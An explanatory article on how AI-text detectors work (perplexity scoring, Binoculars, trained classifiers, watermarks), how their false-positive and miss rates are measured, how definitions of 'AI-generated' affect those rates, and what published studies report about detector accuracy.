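# AI-content detectors: why they make mistakes, and what changes when a detection method is published or hidden

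## How AI-content detectors work and how their errors are counted

An AI-content detector is a program that scores a text, image or other file for signs that an AI system made it. Teachers run detectors on essays, journals on submissions, and online platforms on posts and product reviews. Most detectors have to infer an item's origin from the finished item alone. Others rely on the company behind the generator to add a hidden signal to its output, which the company can later check for. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a benchmark for text detectors, call the first approach passive and the second active.

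Researchers built AI-content detectors before the public had much use for them, and one early tool, GLTR, came out in 2019. Demand grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Edward Tian, then an undergraduate at Princeton, put a detector called GPTZero online in January 2023. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) reports that it went viral that month and that many companies then launched their own detectors. OpenAI released a free classifier on 31 January and withdrew it on 20 July, citing its "low rate of accuracy". GPTZero remained available, but in autumn 2023 it replaced its original method, which measured how predictable a text was, with a classifier trained on examples.

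### Measuring how predictable the words are

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). At each position it gives every possible token a probability, then picks one, usually one of the most likely. A detector can run the same calculation on an existing text, using a language model to find the probability of each token given the text before it. Because AI systems choose likely words, their text tends to get high probabilities in this calculation, as *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of methods, explains, whereas people choose from a wider range of words.

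GLTR colours each word in a text by its rank among a language model's predictions. Words in the top ten are green, the rest of the top hundred are yellow, the rest of the top thousand are red, and all others are purple (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023, *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts*). Machine-written text should have more green words than human writing.

Most later detectors of this family boil the whole text down to one number, its perplexity. The detector takes the logarithm of each word's probability, averages over the text and reverses the sign:

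log-perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Here L is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Detectors that use perplexity treat a low value as evidence that AI wrote the text.

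Raw perplexity can mislead because the detector scores a text without the prompt that produced it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem, after a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are predictable from the request but unlikely to appear together without it. GPT-4's answer had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so perplexity alone would have pointed to a human author.

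Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity. Cross-perplexity measures how improbable one language model's predictions for the passage are according to a closely related model, and it estimates how unpredictable the passage would be if a machine were writing it. An odd topic raises both quantities, so the ratio changes little, whereas a person's word choices mainly raise the log-perplexity. A low ratio therefore points to AI. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars flagged it.

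DetectGPT replaces words in the text with plausible alternatives and checks how far the text's probability falls, on the theory that almost any small change to a model's own output makes it less probable. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison with much less computation.

Detectors in this family need little or no training on examples of AI text, but they need a reference model that resembles the generator, and that resemblance can weaken over time. In *GPTZero*, the company's technical report, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) attribute open-source detectors' poor performance on text from recent commercial systems to ageing reference models. The company has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the explanation is plausible.

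### Training a classifier on examples

A trained classifier learns to separate human from AI text using labelled examples, so nobody has to choose the right statistic in advance. Its makers collect many texts of both kinds, label them, and adjust the weights of a neural network until it gives high scores to the AI texts and low scores to the human ones. They usually start from an existing language model, which has already learned a good deal about how texts are structured. OpenAI trained its classifier on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by a model, which makes it harder for the classifier to tell them apart by topic.

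Such a network uses whatever features separate the human texts from the AI texts in its training data, and these may have nothing to do with authorship. Adam and colleagues give an example from a collection of scientific papers. The human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal capitals and spacing. A classifier could do very well on that collection by checking for capitals. The company says it looks for such shortcuts, with statistical checks and by hand, in a training database that includes 16 million news items and 8 million web articles.

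A detector's makers also have to choose the classes it can assign to a text. If the only classes are human and AI, a score of 50% is ambiguous, because it could mean high confidence that half the text is AI-generated or low confidence about all of it. GPTZero has a third class for mixed documents, and it divides its AI class into pure AI text, human text polished by AI, and AI text rephrased by AI. It also scores each sentence.

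A classifier's accuracy then depends on whether new texts resemble its training examples. Perrone and Romano took two trained classifiers from a 2023 study and tested them on text from four newer models. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human texts, each classifier caught fewer than 3% of the AI texts. Companies that sell classifiers therefore retrain them as new generators appear. Image classifiers are trained the same way, on photographs and generated pictures instead of human and AI text.

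Some detectors combine methods from more than one family. One group of these detectors uses a language model to rewrite the text and measures how much the text changes, since models tend to edit AI text less than human text.

### Testing for a watermark

A watermark test looks for a pattern that the generator put there on purpose. Much later work on text builds on the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published. While writing, the generator does the following at each position:

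1. It runs the previous token through a scrambling function, together with a secret number (the detection key) if the operator wants to keep the watermark private.
2. It uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, for instance half and half.
3. It adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens and then picks the next token in the usual way.

The lists change from one position to the next, and a reader should notice nothing. But anyone with the key can rebuild every list from the text, without running the language model, and count the green tokens.

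A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about half the time. Take a text of 200 words and treat each word as one token. By chance about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. Suppose that 130 are green. The excess is 30, and the test statistic is

z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4 in their examples, and the detector flags any text that scores above it. A text without a watermark does so by chance about three times in 100,000.

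Short watermarked texts are harder to detect. If 26 words out of 40 are green, the green share is the same 65%, but z is only 6/√10, about 1.9, so the text isn't flagged. The watermark is also weaker in predictable text. After "Barack", a model will nearly always write "Obama", whichever list the word is on, because the bonus is too small to change the choice. In a test on about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens each, the scheme caught 98.4% of watermarked texts, and most of those it missed were highly predictable, such as near-copies of text the model had memorised.

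The calculation also assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. A human text that repeats one phrase many times breaks this assumption, because the same pair of words gets the same colour every time. If the phrase happens to contain many tokens of the counted colour, repeating it can inflate the count. Counting each repeated phrase only once removes most of this risk.

The false-positive rate of a watermark test can be calculated, whereas other detectors' rates have to be estimated from samples of human writing. But the test can show only that a generator using a particular key probably produced the text. If it finds no watermark, the author may be a person, a model that doesn't watermark its text, or a model that uses a different key.

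Signed file metadata is often discussed alongside detectors, but it records a file's origin and does not detect AI content. Under the C2PA standard, developed by an industry coalition including Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, a camera, an editing program or an AI generator can attach a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from, so that later tampering shows. Reading the record takes no guesswork. But the record is separate from the content, so it is lost if software saves the file again without it. Schnell (2026) also points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a valid signature does not make the recorded history true or complete.

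### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Whatever the method, a detector produces a number, and somebody has to decide which numbers count as a flag. That cut-off is the threshold. The detector flags an item that scores above it, and it can then go wrong in two ways. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of AI-made items that it fails to flag. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that it does flag, which is one minus the miss rate. (Papers also call the detection rate recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate.)

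An invented example shows how these rates move together. Suppose a detector scores ten human texts and ten AI texts from 0 to 100:

- Human texts: 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 28, 40, 48, 65, 82
- AI texts: 35, 45, 55, 60, 72, 75, 80, 90, 95, 98

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 70 | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 85 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

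With a threshold of 30, the detector flags every AI text but also wrongly flags four of the ten human texts. Raising the threshold to 85 clears all the human texts but misses seven of the ten AI texts. No threshold avoids both kinds of error, because the human text at 82 scores higher than seven of the AI texts. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so to reduce both at once, the detector's makers need scores that better separate human text from AI text.

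When a false accusation is worse than a missed detection, detector makers usually fix the false-positive rate first. They run the detector on a collection of human texts, set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those texts exceed, and report the detection rate at that threshold. Hans and colleagues chose a much stricter limit of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Measuring a rate this low requires a lot of human text, and they said it was the smallest rate they could measure properly with their computing resources.

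A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts in one collection may wrongly flag a quite different share in another. OpenAI set the threshold of its now-withdrawn classifier so that only very confident scores would produce a flag, according to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the page that announced the tool. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier still wrongly flagged 9% of the human texts and missed 74% of the AI ones. The company warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, did significantly worse in languages other than English, and could not judge very predictable text at all, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

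Schnell asks what a detector score of "98% AI-generated" means. It could be a probability, an estimate of how much of the text is AI-like, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage. Even if a detector's error rates are known, they are not enough to calculate the chance that a flagged text is AI-generated. That chance also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all checked texts that are AI-generated.

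### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, or AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen AI item scores above a randomly chosen human item. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every AI item scores above every human one.

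In the invented example, there are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair an AI text with a human text. The AI text has the higher score in 86 of them, so the AUROC is 0.86. But the detector catches only 30% of the AI texts if it is set to flag none of the human texts.

Real detectors show the same gap. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task caught less than 20% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate. In the tests by Adam and colleagues, Binoculars had nearly the same AUROC on student essays (0.835) as on creative writing (0.824), but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 41.9% of the AI essays and only 22.4% of the AI creative writing.

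AUROC gives equal weight to the whole curve, including settings that nobody would use because they flag half of all human writers. The strict end, where the few highest-scoring human texts set the threshold, barely affects the total. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted version in which the weight halves with every five-percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate. Perrone and Romano follow the more common practice of using the detection rate at 1% false positives as their main measure and AUROC as a secondary one. That seems better whenever a flag can hurt somebody, because it describes the detector at a setting that people might choose.

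### Black-box and white-box access

All these figures come from running the detector on items of known origin, and how much an outsider can learn this way depends on their access to the detector. With black-box access, they can submit items and see the verdicts but not how the detector reaches them, which is enough to measure error rates if they have a suitable collection of items. With white-box access, they can also see the detector's inner workings, such as a classifier's weights, or at least the score for each word.

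A public detector may disclose how it works or only let people query it. The inventors of Binoculars published its code, and it uses language models that anyone can download. Anyone can query GPTZero, but the company keeps its architecture and settings secret. Users see more than a verdict, because GPTZero also scores individual sentences and has a feature that identifies the ones that most influenced the result. With a watermark, the main secret is the key. An operator can publish everything, including the key, so that other companies can run the test themselves, or it can keep the key on its own servers and answer queries.

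Confusingly, the literature also uses "black-box" and "white-box" to describe access to the generator. Tang and colleagues call a detection method black-box when its makers have only outside access to the generator, whatever they disclose about the detector. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) likewise uses white-box for the ability to compute the generator's word probabilities, and calls detection by the model's owner "first-party". By Tang and colleagues' definition, Binoculars is a black-box method even though its code is public.

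## What "AI-generated" means when people and machines write together

To count a detector's errors, somebody has to label every test text as human-written or AI-generated. This is easy if one person or one model wrote the whole text. But many people now draft a text and have AI correct it, or have AI draft it and then rewrite it. The right label for such a text depends on what "AI-generated" means.

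In August 2026 Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller answered, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the piece by arguing that what matters is whether an op-ed makes its author's own argument. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute to distinguish who wrote the words, which Pangram assesses, from who had the ideas, which Gigot was talking about.

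### Four definitions and four hard cases

People use "AI-generated" in at least four senses:

- AI produced most of the words.
- AI supplied the ideas, meaning the claims, the events and how they are organised.
- AI touched the text at all.
- Somebody used AI in a way that broke a stated rule.

The table applies them to four common ways of writing. Communities set very different rules, so the last column assumes a rule that lets writers use AI only to correct their language.

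| Case | AI produced most of the words | AI supplied the ideas | AI touched the text | AI use broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI corrects a person's draft | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI translates a person's text | Yes | No | Yes | Arguable |
| AI writes up a person's dictated outline | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| A person rewrites an AI draft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two columns agree on all four cases. (Photographs that people retouch with AI raise the same problem.)

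The corrected draft is an example of AI-edited text, which a person drafts and AI then corrects, polishes or rephrases, lightly or heavily. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors and general-purpose AI models on 24 public datasets, and labels any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. In the lightest edits in one dataset, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, however, calls a text AI-assisted only when the AI editing exceeds a certain amount. Because the definitions conflict, Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, did not score Pangram 4.1 on texts in which AI had worded a person's ideas. That was reasonable, but the 98% accuracy they report for Pangram on prose therefore leaves out the hardest cases.

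Rajendhran and colleagues tested the previous version, Pangram 4, on human essays that a language model had edited. It flagged 54.6% of the essays after minor corrections and 94.3% after rewrites that kept the content.

When AI translates a text, the writer chose every claim but none of the words the reader sees. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation puts AI translations out of scope. A teacher can therefore learn very little from a flag on one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested a similar case, human English texts that software had translated into another language and back. RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 37% of them at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts.

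Rajendhran and colleagues tested the case of the dictated outline directly. They took web documents, had a model write prompts that revealed progressively more of each document's plan, and had AI write a new text from each prompt. AI wrote all the prose, and only the amount of human planning varied. When the prompt contained a full outline of a human document, Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of the resulting texts. Their own detector, IdeaLens, flagged 6.8% of those texts and 94.9% of the texts written from only a topic.

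IdeaLens gets this result by scoring only an outline of the document, a list of short descriptions of what each part does and says. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on outlines of a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI, after paraphrasing the outlines to remove the original phrasing. They also trained a second version on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels. That version behaved like Pangram, so the difference comes from using outlines instead of full text.

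To approximate the human rewrite, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 short stories from outlines of AI-written stories, without seeing the AI's text. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of the stories and IdeaLens flagged 68%. With only 50 stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could plausibly be between 54% and 79%. General-purpose models can also judge separately who wrote a text and who supplied its ideas. When Desai and colleagues asked who had supplied the ideas in stories that people wrote from AI plans, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 98% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%.

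Researchers who build detectors also disagree about how to classify text that people and AI wrote together. *Triospect* (2026) separates a text's content from its expression and counts AI content as AI-generated even after a person has reworded it. *MixDetect* (2026) scores how much AI editing each word shows and adds up the results. The total falls when people edit AI text, rises after more AI editing, and hardly changes when one person edits another's work. Someone still has to choose a threshold before anyone can act on a score like this.

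### The same flags give different error rates

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a detector checks 100 texts, 20 of each kind below, and flags them at rates close to those that Rajendhran and colleagues measured for Pangram 4:

- Written by a person alone: 0 flagged
- Written by a person and corrected by AI: 11 flagged
- Written up by AI from a person's outline: 18 flagged
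- Rewritten by a person from an AI draft: 2 flagged
- Written by AI alone: 20 flagged

| Definition of "AI-generated" | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced most of the words | 13 of 60 (22%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| AI supplied the ideas | 29 of 60 (48%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| AI touched the text at all | 0 of 20 (0%) | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| AI did more than correct the language | 11 of 40 (28%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

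The detector flags the same 51 texts in every row, but its false-positive rate ranges from 0% to 48% because which texts count as human depends on the definition of "AI-generated."

For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recruited 99 people to write short texts in an editor with a built-in AI assistant, which could continue or revise a passage on request. The editor logged every keystroke, prompt and accepted suggestion, so the researchers knew where each word came from. After they discarded texts with long passages pasted in from elsewhere, 362 remained, of which 95 were written without AI. On average, AI supplied about half the words, and a text switched between human and AI writing 23 times.

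One paper collected five definitions of AI-generated text from earlier research and added two of its own. Some depend on where the words came from, judged for the whole document, for a fixed number of alternating passages, or for each sentence. Others also depend on whether the writer's request to the AI, or the AI's contribution, was allowed. The remaining two depend on how the wording compares with a reference collection, either of human writing in general or of the same author's earlier work. Under these two, an AI sentence made of ordinary human phrases can count as human.

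The definitions based on the origin of the words need a cut-off for how much AI is too much:

AI share = number of AI tokens / total number of tokens

A text counts as AI-generated if its share of AI tokens reaches the cut-off. A 400-token text with 160 AI tokens has a share of 40%, so it counts as AI-generated at a cut-off of 10% and as human at 50%. Researchers often don't state the cut-off. Dycke and colleagues found that two widely used collections label every AI-polished document as AI-generated, including some in which no AI tokens survive. In about a third of the AI-polished documents, AI tokens are not the majority.

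They then scored GPTZero and Pangram on their own 362 texts under several definitions, with a cut-off of 50%:

| What counts as AI-generated | GPTZero's false-positive rate | Pangram's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A document that is at least half AI | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| A sentence that is at least half AI | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| An AI sentence that answers the prompt directly or contains a key idea | 50.0% | 56.1% |
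| An AI sentence that came from any request except polishing | 54.3% | 60.1% |

The first row counts documents and the others count sentences, so the increase from the first row to the second partly reflects a harder task. The increase from the second row to the last occurs because a rule that allows polishing counts every polished sentence as human. The detectors still flag many of these sentences because they have access only to the wording, not to the request that produced it.

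The 11.5% figure covers some texts that are partly AI-written, so it doesn't show how often GPTZero wrongly accuses people who write without AI. About 150 of the texts count as human under the half-the-document definition, and roughly a third of those contain some AI writing. Dycke and colleagues also treated every verdict other than "human" as a flag. If a text was 30% AI and GPTZero called it mixed, they recorded a false positive, though many readers would call that verdict correct.

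### What happens to lightly edited text

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (August 2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues studied AI editing using 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Half came from 2013–15, before chatbots, and half from 2023–25. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each abstract: one refined from the abstract alone, one refined with the full article as context, and one written from the article without the abstract.

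| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–15, refined from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–25, original | 15% | 9% |
| 2023–25, refined from the abstract alone | 80% | 49% |
| Both periods, written from the article | 97% | 84–85% |

Changing the detectors' thresholds made little difference. The abstract's subject mattered more. Among the recent refined abstracts, Pangram flagged 74% of those in chemistry and 92% of those in theology.

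Karr and colleagues label each published original as human and each model output as AI, but they call these labels proxies because they did not observe who wrote what. Researchers may have used AI to write the recent originals, so nobody knows how many of the flags on those abstracts are errors. The refined abstracts are hard to label because a person supplied the content and a model reworded it. Karr and colleagues score them both ways. Pangram flags 64% of them, which is a false-positive rate if they count as human and a detection rate, with 36% missed, if they count as AI.

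The editing was also heavier than the term suggests, because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar. Many universities would allow a grammar check but not a rewrite, so the study's conclusion that detectors penalize honest editing goes somewhat beyond its evidence. The study also found that the two detectors flagged at most about 4% of the AI versions after they had gone through a commercial rewriting service.

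Researchers who test detectors against paraphrasing usually paraphrase only the AI texts. In an October 2026 study of nine detectors, Shill and Nandi had the human texts machine-paraphrased as well. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the original human texts, then measured what share of the paraphrased human texts it flagged. The rate ranged from 0% for two detectors that use plain word probabilities to 20% for one version of Fast-DetectGPT. Binoculars flagged 14%, and RADAR flagged 3%. None of the nine is a current commercial detector, so these rates may not apply to Pangram or GPTZero.

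Their comparison also shows that some detectors are partly detecting the paraphraser rather than AI authorship. Binoculars separated paraphrased AI texts from untouched human texts with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure fell to 0.81 when the human texts had gone through the same paraphraser.

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) found the largest effect, in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*. They had ten language models polish 400 human-written articles from 2020 or earlier, with instructions to change 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the text. They tested the commercial detector Originality.AI by hand on 100 of the articles. It classed 92% of the unedited articles as human, but only 12% after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them at the 10% setting.

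However, the models were only instructed to change 10%, and they often changed much more. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that two versions share by the number that appear in either. At the 10% setting, Gemma 3's versions averaged 45% overlap. If both versions have equally many distinct words, Gemma replaced about 38% of them. By the same calculation, Mistral replaced about 21% and Claude 4 Sonnet about 6%. Originality.AI still classed 90% of the articles as human after Claude's edits.

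So part of the collapse reflects heavy edits that were labeled as light. But the amount of editing cannot explain all of it. Llama 4 changed almost exactly as much text as Mistral, yet Originality.AI classed 71% of Llama 4's versions as human, against 12% of Mistral's. Two writers who accept the same amount of AI help can get opposite verdicts because they used different models.

### Where "mixed" verdicts go

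Pangram, like GPTZero, has a "mixed" class. To calculate a single error rate, researchers have to decide whether a mixed text counts as AI, and they do this differently. Dycke and colleagues count every "mixed" verdict as AI. Desai and colleagues calculate an AI share for each text, counting the AI-assisted parts as half, and call the text AI if the share reaches 50%.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (September 2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel show how this choice affects people who almost certainly used no AI. They ran both detectors on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The essays from 2020 to 2022 serve to test for false positives, because ChatGPT came out only one day before the 2022 deadline. The ranges below cover those three years.

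| Verdicts counted as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts raised Pangram's false-positive rate more than tenfold. These flags are errors under any definition of "AI-generated", since the essays predate the tools. The rates per applicant are higher than the rates per essay because each applicant submitted about five essays. If each essay independently has a 2.8% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one in five is 1 − 0.972⁵, or about 13%, close to the 11.9% that Isley and colleagues found for 2022.

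### If the rule bans any AI use

A defender of detectors can reply that many of the "false positives" on AI-edited text correctly flag a violation if the rule bans any AI use, whoever had the ideas. The master's programme had such a rule. From 2023 applicants had to attest that they had not used generative AI, and an existing clause already covered prohibited help with writing and translation. Counting only confident "AI" verdicts therefore probably understates how many applicants broke the rule. In 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that GPTZero confidently judged to be AI, and the figure rises to 76% with "mixed" and less confident verdicts included.

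The reply is right that when these detectors flag a polished text, they are usually detecting real traces of a model. Neither detector flagged any of the untouched 2013–15 abstracts, and in tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English documents that people had written without AI.

But under a strict rule, the same figures also serve as detection rates, and they are poor. GPTZero missed 51% to 62% of the abstracts that Gemini had refined, and Pangram 4 missed 45% of the essays with minor corrections. A university that used these detectors to enforce a total ban would catch some of the students who had AI tidy their prose and miss many others.

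The reply also does not work where the rule allows some AI help, as many university and journal policies do. Anyone reading a flag then needs to know whether AI corrected the text or composed it, and Pangram 3.2 flagged most abstracts of both kinds. A watermark would not distinguish them either, because it can show only that a model probably chose many of the words. To tell permitted help from forbidden help, somebody has to look at how the text was made, for instance by checking its drafts and revision history.

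## How often text detectors are wrong

Published false-positive rates for text detectors range from 0% to 100%, even in studies that use only text from before ChatGPT. The rates vary partly because researchers have tested very different detectors, from simple word-probability scores to the latest commercial classifiers. The results also depend on which human texts the researchers chose, how they generated the AI texts and where they set the detection threshold.

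### The studies of 2023

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is one of two 2023 studies that later papers still often cite. It tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so AI had not written them. The study used the 15 March 2023 versions of Originality.AI, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, a tool from Quill.org and an OpenAI model for recognising GPT-2 text. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

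Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to low perplexity, which means that the text is easy for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which lower perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average flag rate fell to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. Both sets of revised essays contained some AI wording, so the 12% and 57% are not strictly false-positive rates, but the changes show that the detectors were responding to vocabulary.

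Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The two groups of writers also differed in age and in the task they were given, so first language may not explain the whole gap.

In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 12 publicly available tools and two commercial systems, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck. They concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable" and were biased mainly towards classifying text as human. Other tests that year also found that detectors often missed AI text. According to *AI for scientific integrity*, a review of detection tools, GPTZero missed 32% of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 32 university courses, and OpenAI's classifier missed 49%.

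One study found too many false accusations and the other too many misses. These results are compatible because a detector that relies on predictability will flag predictable human writing and miss AI writing with less predictable wording. Neither study provides much evidence about current products, since OpenAI has withdrawn its classifier and GPTZero has changed its method.

### Commercial detectors in 2025

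Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a much larger test at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, taken from novels, résumés, news articles, blog posts, product reviews and restaurant reviews. For each passage, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write one that matched it in topic and length. They scored all the passages with the mid-2025 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.AI, and with RoBERTa, an open classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output.

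The main results use the threshold at which each detector best separated human from AI passages in each genre. At these thresholds, no commercial detector flagged more than 2.4% of the human passages in any genre, and Pangram flagged at most 0.8%. Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI passages from any model in any genre, Originality.AI at most 4.5%, and GPTZero at most 7%. RoBERTa flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

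Those figures are a best case, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors. The thresholds also varied widely between genres. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and anyone else would need their own labelled collection to find such values. The table shows the results when Jabarian and Imas used one threshold for everything, and when they capped the false-positive rate instead. Each range covers the four AI models.

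| Detector | False-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | Miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 | Miss rate with false positives capped at 1% | Miss rate with false positives capped at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.AI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.8–23.0% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.7–99.9% |

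On the same passages, Originality.AI's worst miss rate is 4.5% with the tailored thresholds and 37% with a single threshold. RoBERTa goes from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing.

Jabarian and Imas recommend first setting a cap on how often a detector may flag human writing as AI, then comparing detectors' miss rates only under that cap, because a score of 0.5 means something different on each detector.

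GPTZero missed 100% of the AI text under the 0.5% cap on false positives because the only threshold that met the cap was so high that GPTZero flagged nothing. Its false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which means that it gave about 14 of the 1,992 human passages scores near the maximum, and the cap allows only nine. With about five fewer of those errors, it would have met the cap while missing less than 3% of the AI text. This version's scores bunched at the extremes, so users had little room to make it stricter. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test that, since a single error already amounts to 0.05%.

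All three commercial detectors did worse on short texts. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the product reviews, which averaged 80 words, and 0.5% of the novel excerpts, which averaged 967. Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of fewer than 50 words, leaving out Originality.AI because it returned no score for some of them. Wrong flags in this test were most common on restaurant reviews, at 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Pangram missed at most 7% of the short reviews and blog posts written by any one AI model, and GPTZero missed at most 20%. Both did worse on short news items by Claude Opus 4, where Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero 44%, but the sample may have been as small as nine items, since those percentages match two and four misses out of nine.

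They also put the AI passages through a commercial rewriting service marketed as making AI text look human. Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. But a year later, Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged at most about 4% of their AI-written abstracts after rewriting. The two studies used different texts and versions of Pangram, and rewriting services change, so a good result against one service can quickly go out of date.

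### Epoch AI's test of June 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human-written texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, with equal numbers from blog posts, fiction and scientific papers. All dated from before 2022, and Epoch AI checked each one against an archived copy.

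The AI texts came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each author, each model wrote one passage imitating that author and another on the same topic from a short, plain request. That gave 297 passages of each type.

| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero, May 2026 model | Originality.AI Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
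| Imitations missed, all genres | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

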